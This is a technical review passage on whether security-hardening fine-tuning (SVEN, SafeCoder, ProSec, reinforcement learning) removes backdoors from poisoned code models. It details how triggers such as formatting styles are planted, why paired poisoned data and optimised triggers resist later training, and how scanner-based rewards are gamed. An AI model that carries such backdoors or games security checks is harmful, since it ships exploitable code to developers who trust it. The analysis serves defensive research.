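Someone who downloads a poisoned model usually has one of these two kinds. The attacks by Schuster, Aghakhani, Yan and their colleagues all target code completion, and most people who want an assistant download a finished one. SafeCoder as published fits a narrower case, in which developers instruction-tune a poisoned base model themselves. He et al. did not test any of these cases with a poisoned model.

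A practical reason for excluding finished assistants is that many go through several more stages of training after instruction tuning. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) point out in *ProSec* that returning to the instruction stage means repeating expensive work and may throw away what the later stages added.

A developer can still apply SafeCoder's losses to a model that has already been instruction-tuned. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that doing this to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B raised the share of secure programs from 75.9% to 87.2% on one benchmark and from 61.9% to 70.8% on another, although fewer programs were both correct and secure. So SafeCoder can change a model's ordinary coding habits at this stage, but with less assurance that the model remains useful.

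### Later methods change the training signal

SafeCoder learns from fixed examples that other people wrote. The simplest later variant keeps fixed examples but drops the vulnerable half. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train models on secure code alone. This removed more weaknesses than any of the three prompting strategies they tried. Some of the repairs introduced new flaws, often because the added input checks were faulty.

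*Preference training* uses both programs but scores them against each other. Xu and colleagues designed ProSec for models that have finished all their other training. A separate language model writes tasks likely to provoke a given weakness, and the target model attempts them. When a static analyser finds a flaw, the target model receives a description of it and tries to fix its own code. ProSec pairs successful fixes with the original attempts.

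Let A(y) be the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to program y. For a fixed program f and a vulnerable program v, the loss is

L = − log σ( β · [A(f) − A(v)] − γ ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here β sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap between the two programs, and γ sets how wide the gap should be. Because the loss depends only on this gap, training could widen it by making both programs less likely, as long as the vulnerable one's likelihood falls further. ProSec also includes pairs for ordinary tasks in which the normal answer is preferred to the security fix, so that the model doesn't add security code where it has no purpose.

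ProSec cut the share of vulnerable programs generated by the instruction-tuned CodeLlama-7B from 52.0% to 26.0%. The same preference training on SafeCoder's pairs cut it to 40.3%, and the share was 42.9% for a CodeLlama-7B that received SafeCoder during instruction tuning. ProSec's advantage therefore comes largely from its data, which target the model's own mistakes.

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) combines preference training with SafeCoder's masks. The preference loss compares only the tokens that differ between the secure and insecure programs in each pair, while ordinary next-token training covers the rest of the secure program. Without the next-token training, models tended to produce code that didn't parse, which a scanner may count as secure. The training set has about 10,000 synthetic Python pairs covering 431 CWEs, compared with SafeCoder's 25. Wider coverage makes it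 more likely that some pair resembles an attacker's payload, but the pairs still don't contain the attacker's trigger.

ProSec has particular difficulty with backdoors because its vulnerable examples come from the target model. If a poisoned model writes the payload only after an odd comment, the synthetic tasks will almost never elicit it, and no training pair will contain it. The tasks could, however, contain a contextual trigger. For example, a task about web pages could set off the template backdoor. If the analyser recognised the payload, training would then penalise it directly.

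*Reinforcement learning* needs no pairs. The model writes several programs for a prompt, a scoring system rates each one, and training makes the higher-rated programs more likely. The result depends heavily on the scorer. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to detect vulnerabilities and used its output as the score. An empty program would pass this check, so they also rewarded code similar in length and structure to the model's original answer. Training raised the share of secure programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on the CyberSecEval benchmark from 61.5% to 69.4%.

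FALCON, a system by Le and colleagues, scores programs by attacking them. A language model writes scripts that run each new program with hostile inputs, and fixed rules then check, for example, whether the program crashed or leaked a planted secret. During reinforcement learning, a program loses its security reward only if these rules detect a violation. The other half of the reward comes from unit tests.

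Training against a scanner can teach a model to raise its score without writing better code. On Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Le and colleagues also tried a static-analysis reward and a learned one. Both rewards kept rising during training, but the share of programs that passed separate tests of function and security eventually fell. The static-analysis run reached 38.8% on those tests and the learned-reward run 29.5%, compared with 49.3% for FALCON.

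Scoring code by attacking it could also help detect payloads that CodeBreaker disguises, because the vulnerability must still be exploitable and a suitable attack would reveal it. This helps only if the poisoned model writes the payload during training, and prompts without the trigger should not cause it to do so.

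## What training without the trigger can and cannot change

Hardening data almost never contain an attacker's trigger, so any effect on the backdoor has to carry over from training on prompts without the trigger. The loss functions alone don't show how much will carry over, but simple arithmetic shows how large a change removing the backdoor would require and what would have to be true inside the network for hardening to produce that change.

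### How large a shift the backdoor requires

A poisoned model writing the profile-page function has to choose between `render_template` and the unsafe template call. It might write the unsafe call 5% of the time without the trigger and 95% of the time with it. These figures are invented but realistic, since the backdoor that Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) planted in *Poison with Style* had rates of 3.2% and 94.9%.

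Percentages are a poor scale for comparing changes, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. *Log-odds* avoid this problem. For a probability p, the log-odds are

z = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A rate of 50% corresponds to log-odds of zero, 5% to −2.94 and 95% to +2.94. The trigger raises the rate of unsafe calls from 5% to 95%, so it adds 5.89 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 361. Suppose hardening lowers the log-odds by 2 both with and without the trigger.

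| Context | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | −2.94 | −4.94 | 5% | 0.7% |
| With the trigger | +2.94 | +0.94 | 95% | 72% |

Bringing the triggered rate down to 5% takes a shift of about 5.9. The same shift would cut the untriggered rate to about 1 in 7,000.

A shift of 2 is close to what the published methods achieve on average with clean models. On familiar weaknesses, SVEN's gain on CodeGen-2.7B amounts to a shift of 2.1, and SafeCoder's gain over ordinary instruction tuning on StarCoder-1B amounts to a shift of 1.9.

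The shift on a single task can be much larger. SVEN's result on the Jinja2 prompt corresponds to a shift of roughly 5.9, just enough to reduce a rate of 95% to 5%. This estimate is rough because it rests on an average of 0.2 insecure programs per run. SVEN was also correcting a habit learned from ordinary training data rather than a planted backdoor. Still, the result shows that a shift of the required size is possible.

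Theory gives some reason to assume, as a starting point, that the shift is equal with and without the trigger. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, analyse prompts and prefixes as evidence that updates a model's predictions roughly as Bayes' rule would. Under Bayes' rule, the effects of independent pieces of evidence on the log-odds add together. If a trigger adds 5.89 to the log-odds of the payload and a secure prefix subtracts 2, their combined effect is +3.89, which still favours the payload. Real networks may combine the two differently, so this is only a baseline.

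### Why the push fades

Hardening may also run out of force before it produces a shift of 5.9. In a choice between one secure and one vulnerable token, the usual loss on the secure token is

L = −ln(1 − p) = ln(1 + eᶻ)

where p is the probability of the vulnerable token. Its gradient with respect to the log-odds is

dL/dz = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ) = p

The push towards the secure token therefore equals the probability of the vulnerable token, so it drops from 0.05 to 0.007 as the rate falls from 5% to 0.7%.

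When the model chooses between two options, SafeCoder's unlikelihood loss doubles this push, but the push fades at the same rate. The push from ProSec's preference loss also fades once the model clearly prefers the fixed program to the vulnerable one. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) derives a similar rule for fine-tuning in general, in which changes to a model's features and outputs are proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the correct label.

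The effect builds up over a training run. If each unit of training lowers z by the current value of p, then moving the log-odds from z₀ down to z₁ takes

T = (z₀ − z₁) + e^(−z₁) − e^(−z₀)

units. Lowering the untriggered rate from 5% to 0.7% takes about 123 units. Lowering the untriggered log-odds by the full 5.89 takes about 6,850, or 55 times as much. If the training examples contained the trigger, the push would start at 0.95, and about 25 units would bring the triggered rate from 95% to 5%. So even if every change carried over perfectly, training without the trigger would take roughly 275 times as long. He and colleagues trained most of their models for only two passes through the data.

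The calculation behind these numbers assumes plain gradient descent on a single choice. SafeCoder uses Adam, a training algorithm that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a small gradient can still have a noticeable effect if no larger ones compete with it. The ordinary instruction examples in SafeCoder's mixture do produce competing gradients. The factor of 275 suggests that the difference is large, but it is not a forecast.

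SVEN's contrastive loss partly escapes the problem. Let p be the probability of the unsafe call under the secure prefix and q its probability under the vulnerable prefix. When SVEN trains on a vulnerable program, the contrastive push on the secure prefix is

(1 − p) · p / (p + q)

If the two prefixes initially have the same effect, p equals q and the push is almost one half, even when p is only 5%. Once the model writes the unsafe call 90% of the time under the vulnerable prefix, the push drops to 0.05. SVEN therefore gives the model a strong early correction that SafeCoder lacks, as long as SVEN's training data contain the relevant vulnerable code.

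### How much carries over to triggered prompts

So far, the arithmetic has assumed that a change on untriggered prompts carries over in full. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how training on one example changes a model's prediction on another. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, splits this influence into three factors: the similarity of the two examples, the prediction gap on the training example, and a normalisation term. The normalisation term drops out for log-odds in a two-way choice. If U is an untriggered training example and T is the same prompt with the trigger, one small training step changes the triggered log-odds by approximately

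Δz(T) = −η · K(T, U) · p(U)

Here η is the learning rate and p(U) is the fading push. K(T, U) measures similarity as the sum, over all weights, of each weight's effect on the log-odds of T times its effect on the log-odds of U. It is large when the same weights drive both choices.

The transfer ratio, r, is K(T, U) divided by K(U, U). If hardening shifts the untriggered log-odds by 2, it shifts the triggered log-odds by 2r. The table applies this to the model with rates of 5% and 95%.

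| Transfer ratio r | Triggered rate after an untriggered shift of 2 | Untriggered shift required for a triggered rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | no shift is enough |
| 0.5 | 87% | 11.8 |
| 1 | 72% | 5.9 |
| 2 | 26% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.5% | 2.0 |

The ratio depends on how the backdoor is wired into the model. In the simplest arrangement, the trigger has a weight of its own:

z = a + b · t

where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. In the example, a is −2.94 and b is 5.89. The gradient for b is p · t, which is zero for every prompt without the trigger. Hardening can lower a, and this helps in both contexts equally, so r is 1. But it never touches b, which is the backdoor.

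In another arrangement, the trigger works by strengthening an internal feature that ordinary prompts also activate a little, such as a general tendency to write unescaped templates. Let u be the strength of that feature, with u = 1 on untriggered prompts and u = 3 on triggered ones:

z = c + w · u

Matching the original rates then requires c = −5.89 and w = 2.94. Training without the trigger lowers c and w by equal amounts, so the triggered log-odds fall twice as fast as the untriggered ones and r is 2. Lowering the untriggered log-odds by 2 now cuts the triggered rate to 26%. Reducing that rate to 5% takes about 345 units of training instead of 6,850. With this wiring, hardening could plausibly remove most of the backdoor even if the trigger never appears in the training data.

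Hardening probably can't do much to change how strongly training on one example affects the model's behavior on another. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) compared the similarities between examples during fine-tuning with those at the start and found a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two sets, which suggests that fine-tuning mostly amplifies features a model already has. Neither result concerns backdoors, but together they suggest that r depends largely on the state of the model when the attacker finished with it.

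### Why the transfer may be small

Attackers have good reason to keep the two contexts apart. Tran and colleagues explicitly aim for vulnerable code with the trigger and secure code without it, and they train on equal numbers of both kinds of example. Training on the secure examples reduces any weight that raises the payload's probability in both contexts, but not a weight that responds only to the trigger. Paired data should therefore favour the separate wiring, in which training without the trigger cannot change b. Hardening then repeats the secure half of the attacker's data, which the poisoned model already fits well.

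An attacker can also optimise the trigger to survive later training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports nearly perfect survival for such triggers.

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, studied models that switch to toxic language when the input contains a trigger. The parts most important to the backdoor were the initial token embeddings and the early MLP modules, which process each token separately. If some units in these modules respond almost only to the trigger's tokens, text without those tokens gives them almost no gradient. SafeCoder would then leave them nearly unchanged, and SVEN doesn't train them at all. Code backdoors may work differently, particularly if the trigger is a formatting style spread over a whole file.

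Another obstacle is that the reference model in SVEN's KL term is poisoned. This does little direct harm when the trigger is a rare phrase, because a well-poisoned model predicts much the same as a clean one on untriggered code. The term only discourages changes that might also have affected the backdoor.

The problem is worse when the trigger is an everyday piece of code, such as a Flask import. Suppose a training function contains that import and a safe template call, but the security fix concerns a database query elsewhere in the function. SVEN marks the template call as unchanged code, so only the KL term applies there. The poisoned reference gives the unsafe call a probability of 95% at that point. If the secure prefix had already reduced this to 5%, the penalty would be

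0.05 · ln(0.05/0.95) + 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.65

or 4.2 after SVEN's weighting of 1.6. Training would then push the hardened model back towards the payload. SafeCoder's ordinary exercises could do the opposite. If one of them contained the same import and the safe call, its loss would push directly against the backdoor.

No experiment has isolated this effect on a poisoned model, but the KL term restrains hardening on clean ones. When He and Vechev raised its weight above 1.6 on CodeGen-2.7B, security control weakened. The problem extends beyond prefixes, because when He and colleagues adapted SVEN's losses to fine-tune all of a model's weights, they still used the model from before hardening as the reference.

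The payload may also fall outside the hardening data. One of the five weaknesses Tran and colleagues planted is CWE-20, improper input validation, and neither SVEN nor SafeCoder trains on it. On the 13 CWEs furthest from its training data, SVEN's average shift on a clean model was about 0.3 in log-odds, which would lower a triggered rate from 95% to 93%. An attacker who has seen a published hardening dataset can pick a weakness that it omits.

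### Why hardening could still work

The poisoned model already writes the secure call on nearly every untriggered prompt. The opposing case is therefore that hardening only has to get the model to do the same in one more context, not teach it anything new about templates. According to Petrov and colleagues, prefixes do this kind of task well.

The attacker's training does not necessarily make the model process triggered prompts separately. Tran and colleagues compared the internal states of their poisoned models at the last token of triggered and untriggered prompts. In a two-dimensional plot, the two groups overlapped after the first and eighth blocks of the network and were only slightly separate after the sixteenth. If the model processes both kinds of prompt in nearly the same way, it uses many of the same weights for both, so training on untriggered prompts should also affect its behavior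 on triggered ones. The plot is limited evidence, however, because two dimensions can hide a small but consistent difference, and the models' outputs show that some difference exists.

Even if the trigger has its own weights, its influence must pass through the part of the model that scores the next token, which uses the same weights in every context. If hardening lowers the score of the token that begins the unsafe call, that score can therefore fall whether or not the trigger is present. This probably works best when the call appears in the hardening data and has few legitimate uses. It works less well against a payload that starts with the same tokens as safe code and differs only in an argument.

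The fading push may also matter less than the single-choice calculation suggests. A poisoned model still has the ordinary insecure habits of a clean one. It may answer the template prompts perfectly and still write vulnerable database queries 40% of the time, so those examples keep producing strong gradients. The total change in the triggered log-odds is a sum over all the training examples:

Δz(T) = −η · Σⱼ K(T, j) · p(j)

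Training on an SQL injection example could make the payload less likely if the model uses the same general feature for handling untrusted input in both cases. The small gains on unfamiliar CWEs suggest that such features are weak in the models tested so far, but newer models may have stronger ones.

A prefix also has the advantage that every later token, including each token of the payload, can attend to it. Within a single layer, though, its effect seems close to the equal shift of the baseline. Petrov and colleagues found that attention to a trained prefix is distributed across its positions in nearly the same pattern whatever the input, so the prefix shifts the layer's output in nearly the same direction with or without the trigger. That would lower both rates but leave the gap between them.

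The limit applies only within a layer, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) also notes, so a prefix could make later layers attend less to the trigger. Wang and colleagues found that such changes grow with the length of the prefix, and SVEN's prefix is very short. More importantly, no training example rewards SVEN for ignoring the trigger, so any such effect would be accidental.

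The best measured support for the opposing case, that training without the trigger can remove a backdoor, comes from training unrelated to security. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned a poisoned GPT-Neo-2.7B, an early open model, on ordinary text. The attack succeeded 97% of the time before this fine-tuning and 6% after fine-tuning on a collection of books, the same rate as for the original unpoisoned model. The rate was 13% after fine-tuning on web pages and 37% after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. The number of steps needed to remove the backdoor didn't seem to depend on how long the attacker had trained the model.

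The fading push can't explain these results, because the new text gave the model almost no practice at the choice the attacker had tampered with. More likely, general training moved the weights far enough to undo much of the attacker's work. The model's accuracy on ordinary inputs also fell from 93% to 87% after training on the books. The original model scored 83%, so the model may have been forgetting everything the attacker taught it, not just the backdoor. SafeCoder could have a similar effect if it trains for long enough, but SVEN could not, because it never changes the weights.

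### Telling the two accounts apart

A drop in the triggered rate doesn't show which account is right, because both predict one. The way testers report the drop can also mislead. When hardening lowers the log-odds by 2 in both contexts, the triggered rate falls by 23 percentage points and the untriggered rate by only 4.3, so hardening seems to work better on the backdoor. In relative terms, the triggered rate falls by 24% and the untriggered rate by 86%, which suggests the opposite.

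The useful measurement is the gap between triggered and untriggered log-odds on pairs of prompts that differ only in the trigger. In the example, the gap starts at 5.9. If it stays there while both rates fall, hardening has made the payload less likely in general but hasn't weakened the trigger. If the gap narrows, hardening has weakened the planted link between trigger and payload. The shared-feature model predicts a gap of 3.9 after an untriggered shift of 2. If the gap widens, most of the improvement went to the untriggered prompts, which were already fairly safe.

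Full removal means a gap of zero. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines removal similarly, as a model answering triggered prompts as though the trigger were absent. A low triggered rate alone doesn't meet that standard. After a large enough equal shift, a model could write the payload only 5% of the time with the trigger, while its odds of writing it were still 361 times as high with the trigger as without.

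Testers should calculate the log-odds from the model's token probabilities where possible, because counting completions estimates very low rates poorly. At a rate of 0.7%, a run of 400 completions would contain only about three vulnerable programs, and chance could easily make that one or six. With access to the weights, testers can also estimate the transfer ratio before hardening by computing K(T, U) and K(U, U) on a model they have poisoned themselves. A ratio well above 1 would favour the shared-feature account. A ratio of 1 or less would mean that hardening has to push the untriggered rate far below any ordinary target before the triggered rate becomes safe.

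## Direct tests of hardening on poisoned code models

Two published studies have applied SVEN to models with a planted backdoor, and they reach opposite conclusions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* that SVEN and several similar methods roughly halved the number of vulnerable programs generated from triggered prompts. Tran and colleagues found a larger drop but attributed it to SVEN breaking the code. Neither study reports rates of vulnerable code for both triggered and untriggered prompts before and after SVEN, so neither shows directly whether SVEN weakened the link between trigger and payload. Nobody appears to have published a test of SafeCoder on a poisoned model.

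### Seven methods and 36 prompts

Lee and colleagues compared seven ways to fine-tune code models for security with little compute. Three were SVEN, ordinary prefix-tuning and LoRA. Of the other four, prompt-tuning learns vectors only for the input, not for every layer. P-tuning also adds vectors to the input but produces them with a small extra network. QLoRA compresses the model's weights to four bits each before applying LoRA. (IA)³ learns multipliers that strengthen or weaken signals inside the model.

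The training data came from a public collection of Python files. Scanners and three security experts repaired or removed vulnerable code, which left 140,668 secure snippets, nearly 90 times the number of functions in SVEN's original data. Six of the methods used the usual next-token loss on these snippets. For SVEN, Lee and colleagues list a loss weighted 0.7 towards security and 0.3 towards working code. This differs from the three losses that He and Vechev published, so the SVEN results apply to a variant of the method. SVEN also needs vulnerable programs for contrast, and Lee and colleagues don't explain where those came from.

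For the poisoning test, Lee and colleagues repeated the TrojanPuzzle attack on the six-billion-parameter version of CodeGen. They planted payloads for four weaknesses and used nine triggered prompts for each. The attack did not lower the model's score on HumanEval, a standard coding test. The original and poisoned models both solved 26% of the problems on the first attempt. They then applied each method to the poisoned model and counted the prompts that still produced vulnerable code.

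| Weakness (9 prompts each) | No defence | SVEN | Prefix-tuning | Prompt-tuning | P-tuning | LoRA | (IA)³ | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unsafe loading of outside data (CWE-502) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
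| Total of 36 | 19 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 |

Every method lowered the total, but nine prompts per weakness is a very small sample. For a result of 5 out of 9, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 21% to 86%. For 0 out of 9, it extends up to 34%, so the zeros for cross-site scripting don't establish that the backdoor is gone.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if two models were equally vulnerable. That probability is about 3% for the fall from 5 to 0 on cross-site scripting and 13% for SVEN's fall from 5 to 1. The table contains 28 such comparisons, so one result at the 3% level would not be surprising even if none of the methods worked.

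The totals are more informative. The probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance is 0.6% for the fall from 19 to 7 and 5.4% for SVEN's fall from 19 to 10. This test treats the two sets of outputs as independent, although they came from the same 36 prompts. If SVEN fixed the output for nine prompts and made none newly vulnerable, a paired test would put the probability at 0.4%. Lee and colleagues report only the counts, so the paired result is unknown. Prefix-tuning and prompt-tuning very probably reduced vulnerable output, and SVEN probably did too. Their ranking is much less certain, since the difference between 10 and 7 could easily be chance.

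### The SQL injection row

Prefix-tuning, prompt-tuning, (IA)³ and QLoRA all gave more SQL injection than the undefended model, but the increases could easily be due to chance. The largest was from 3 to 5, under QLoRA, and two equally vulnerable models would differ by at least that much 64% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that the methods may have altered how the poisoned model writes code, since they found that injection flaws were among the easiest to reduce in unpoisoned models, with a drop of about 92% under prompt- and prefix-tuning.

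The model may also never have learned the SQL injection backdoor. When Rubel and colleagues tried to plant one in the same size of CodeGen with a TrojanPuzzle-type attack, 6% of prompts produced the payload at least once in ten attempts, with or without the trigger. Tran and colleagues had a similar result using a fixed phrase as the trigger. Their model wrote code vulnerable to SQL injection in 27.5% of cases with the trigger and 28.8% without it. If the attack by Lee and colleagues failed in the same way, the three vulnerable outputs were ordinary insecure code, and the row is not evidence about removing a backdoor. SVEN's tendency to leave SQL queries incomplete, which *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (2024) found on one prompt, could also affect the count.

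Without the SQL injection row, SVEN's count falls from 16 to 7 out of 27, and prefix-tuning and prompt-tuning both fall from 16 to 3. That makes the methods look better, but leaving out only that row is selective, because Lee and colleagues don't report whether any of the four backdoors worked.

### What the missing controls leave open

They could have checked by running the same prompts without the trigger, or by giving the triggered prompts to a clean model, but they report neither result. They compared the clean and poisoned models only on HumanEval, which measures whether code works, not whether it is secure.

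In Lee and colleagues' main benchmark, which used 81 other prompts covering 13 weaknesses, 35% of the unpoisoned CodeGen's programs that compiled were vulnerable. At that rate, 36 prompts would yield about 13 vulnerable programs without any attack, compared with the 19 they counted. SVEN and prompt-tuning each lowered the benchmark rate to 22%, which would mean about 8 in 36. On the poisoned model, they counted 10 with SVEN and 7 with prompt-tuning.

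So the hardened poisoned models did about as well as hardened clean models might have done. Hardening may have removed nearly all of the backdoor, or the backdoor may have added only about six vulnerable programs and hardening mostly corrected the other 13. The comparison is rough, since the prompts differ and the clean model's rate on the 36 triggered prompts may be much lower. In the tests by Aghakhani and colleagues, clean CodeGen never wrote the unsafe template call. But Lee and colleagues seem to have counted every instance of a weakness, not only the planted payload, so the template result doesn't show that a clean model's rate would be low by their count.

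The (IA)³ result is a further reason for doubt. On the unpoisoned CodeGen, this method lowered the share of compiling programs judged secure from 64.9% to 59.1%. On the poisoned model, it still cut the vulnerable count from 19 to 11, nearly as much as SVEN. Chance alone would produce a drop this large about 10% of the time. If the drop is real, it probably has little to do with learning to write secure code. Lee and colleagues could have tested this by training another copy of the poisoned model on their Python files as they were before the security cleaning.

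The sampling temperature for the poisoning test is also not reported. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at zero it always picks the likeliest one. On the unpoisoned CodeGen, hardening helped at some temperatures but not at others. The table shows the share of all outputs that both compiled and passed the security checks.

| Temperature | No hardening | SVEN | Prompt-tuning |
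|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.2% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 58.0% | 67.9% |

If the same pattern holds for poisoned models, a repeat of the 36-prompt test at temperature zero might show little or no benefit.

In their list of contributions, Lee and colleagues call these methods an effective defence against poisoned training data and say that both prompt-tuning and prefix-tuning eliminate cross-site scripting and unsafe loading. However, their table shows one remaining case of unsafe loading under prefix-tuning. The data support the more cautious conclusion they reach later in the paper, that the methods are insufficient against SQL injection and path traversal.

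### A trigger made of formatting

Poison with Style, an attack by Tran and colleagues, targets programmers who never type anything suspicious. The trigger is the code layout produced by Yapf, an automatic Python formatter. Many programmers have a formatter in their editor, so all their code carries the trigger. The attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it on a sharing site such as Hugging Face, advertising it as secure and good at matching the user's style.

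The fine-tuning has two rounds. In the first, the model completes about 100,000 real scripts, each formatted in one of five popular Python styles, and learns to recognise the styles. The second round plants a single weakness, using 13,638 to 32,706 examples depending on the weakness. Half of the examples pair a Yapf-formatted prompt with a vulnerable answer, and the rest pair a prompt without Yapf formatting with a secure answer.

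In both rounds, the answer begins with a sentence identifying the input's formatting, such as Yapf style. The programmer sees only the code that follows. This sentence turns a trigger spread over a whole file into a short phrase in the model's output, just before the function. Tran and colleagues include it as a simple reasoning step. It may also make the backdoor harder to remove, because hardening would have to change what the model writes after that sentence.

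They measured the attack much more thoroughly than Lee and colleagues did, using about 800 test prompts per weakness and a clean model for comparison. With the trigger present, the poisoned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct produced vulnerable code at an average rate of 87% over the five weaknesses, compared with 12% for the clean model on the same prompts. Without the trigger, the averages were 17% for the poisoned model and 18% for the clean one.

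The poisoned version of a smaller model, CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat, was sometimes much safer than the original because the secure half of the attacker's data had hardened it. Without the trigger, its rate of path traversal vulnerabilities was 13%, compared with 39% for the clean model.

The attack reduced the models' ability to write working code by more than Tran and colleagues suggest. Their abstract gives a loss below 5% for the model poisoned with CWE-20 (improper input validation), but their table shows that its scores fell by 5.4 percentage points on HumanEval and 6.9 on MBPP, both tests of whether generated code works. The HumanEval score of the model poisoned with SQL injection fell from 85.4% to 73.8%.

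The choice of scanner also affects what a tester would find. The researchers used CodeQL both to select the vulnerable training examples and to evaluate the results, so it detects these payloads by design. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta, detected none of the vulnerable programs for CWE-20, path traversal or cross-site scripting.

### How much of SVEN's effect was broken code

Tran and colleagues describe their SVEN test in only a few sentences. They report that SVEN lowered the triggered rate to about 20%, but the share of programs that compile fell from 99% to 53%. They conclude that the attack success rate fell mainly because so much of the code was broken.

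This concern is reasonable because they divide the number of vulnerable programs by the number of prompts, so a program that fails to compile usually counts as harmless. Tessa and colleagues saw the same problem with SVEN on an unpoisoned model. 46% of its programs failed to run, but CodeQL rated 66% as secure, so some of the broken programs must have passed as secure.

But the figures don't support broken code as the whole explanation. If all the vulnerable programs were among the 53% that compiled, the vulnerable share of working programs was

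0.20 / 0.53 = 38%

The vulnerable share of compiled programs after SVEN would be lower if CodeQL also flagged some programs that didn't compile. Before SVEN, that share was probably about 88%, since the triggered rate averaged 86% or 87% on the two models with full results and nearly all programs compiled. So the vulnerable share fell by more than half even among programs that compiled.

Breakage explains only part of the drop in the triggered rate from 87% to the reported 20%. If SVEN had broken vulnerable and secure programs equally often and changed nothing else, the rate would have fallen to about 47%. Even if every newly broken program would otherwise have been vulnerable, breakage would have lowered the rate by only 46 points, to 41%. SVEN must therefore also have made the working code safer.

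This calculation assumes that the compile rates come from triggered prompts and that the starting rate was close to the average. If Tran and colleagues tested only the SQL injection backdoor, which had a starting rate of 67%, breakage could, at most, account for nearly all of the fall. They may have tested only that backdoor, since they don't name the model or give separate results for each weakness, but they describe a related SVEN figure as covering all the weaknesses.

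The backdoor may have remained even though the working code was safer. The fall from 88% to 38% is a shift of about 2.5 in log-odds, close to what SVEN achieves on clean models, so SVEN could have caused it by lowering the log-odds equally with and without the trigger. The untriggered rate for SVEN would help settle this, but Tran and colleagues don't report it. The remaining 38% is also hard to judge without knowing which model it came from, because clean models differ. On triggered prompts, the clean Qwen model averaged 12%, while the clean CodeQwen model averaged 24% over the four weaknesses with results.

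It is unclear why SVEN did so much damage here, when in tests by Lee and colleagues it slightly raised the share of CodeGen and CodeLlama programs that compiled. The difference might come from the output format. The poisoned models normally write a sentence about style and then put the code between two tags, while SVEN's original training data consist of plain functions. A prefix trained on such data could easily disrupt the format and make the extracted code unusable. If so, the damage reflects a poor fit between SVEN and these chat models, and a version trained on correctly formatted answers might do better. Tran and colleagues don't describe how they trained the prefix.

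### Fine-tuning on secure scripts

They report much fuller results for ordinary fine-tuning on secure code. They used LoRA to fine-tune the poisoned CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat on about 8,000 secure scripts from the data for *Sleeper Agents*, an earlier study of backdoors by Hubinger and colleagues. In a second experiment, they divided a similar set of scripts among the five formatting styles, including Yapf. They also tried BEEAR, an adversarial training method designed to remove backdoors. Each table cell gives the triggered rate, then the untriggered rate.

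| Weakness | No defence | Secure scripts | Secure scripts in five styles | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 97.6% / 2.8% | 97.8% / 2.8% | 88.6% / 20.5% | 93.4% / 5.5% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 85.8% / 13.2% | 81.9% / 13.7% | 83.4% / 18.5% | 81.8% / 13.5% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 90.7% / 22.3% | 82.3% / 41.6% | 82.3% / 41.6% | 87.8% / 24.2% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 85.8% / 23.8% | 84.6% / 27.0% | 84.4% / 27.0% | 80.7% / 26.3% |
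| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 72.4% / 17.2% | 60.2% / 16.5% | not reported | 57.8% / 14.9% |

Plain fine-tuning on secure scripts left every backdoor working, and the average triggered rate fell only from 86% to 81%. With about 800 prompts per weakness, the 12-point drop for SQL injection is too large to be chance, but the small changes for CWE-20 and cross-site scripting could be.

Tran and colleagues overstate in places how well the attack survives. They write that the fine-tuned model still produces vulnerable code more than 75% of the time, and that the rate under BEEAR stays above 80% for every weakness. For SQL injection, their table gives 60.2% after fine-tuning and 57.8% under BEEAR. They also describe fine-tuning as slightly more effective against cross-site scripting, but the rate fell by only 1.2 points there, and it fell most for SQL injection and command injection. These mistakes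 don't change the overall result, because the triggered rate remains far above the untriggered one in every row of the table.

A more serious limitation is that the fine-tuning did not harden the model even on untriggered prompts. A successful method should lower the untriggered rate, as SVEN and SafeCoder do on clean models, but here the average rose from 16% to 20%. For command injection it nearly doubled, to 41.6%, above the clean model's 30.1%. The experiment therefore shows that 8,000 secure scripts are not enough to remove this backdoor, but not whether hardening that works on ordinary prompts would also fail on triggered ones.

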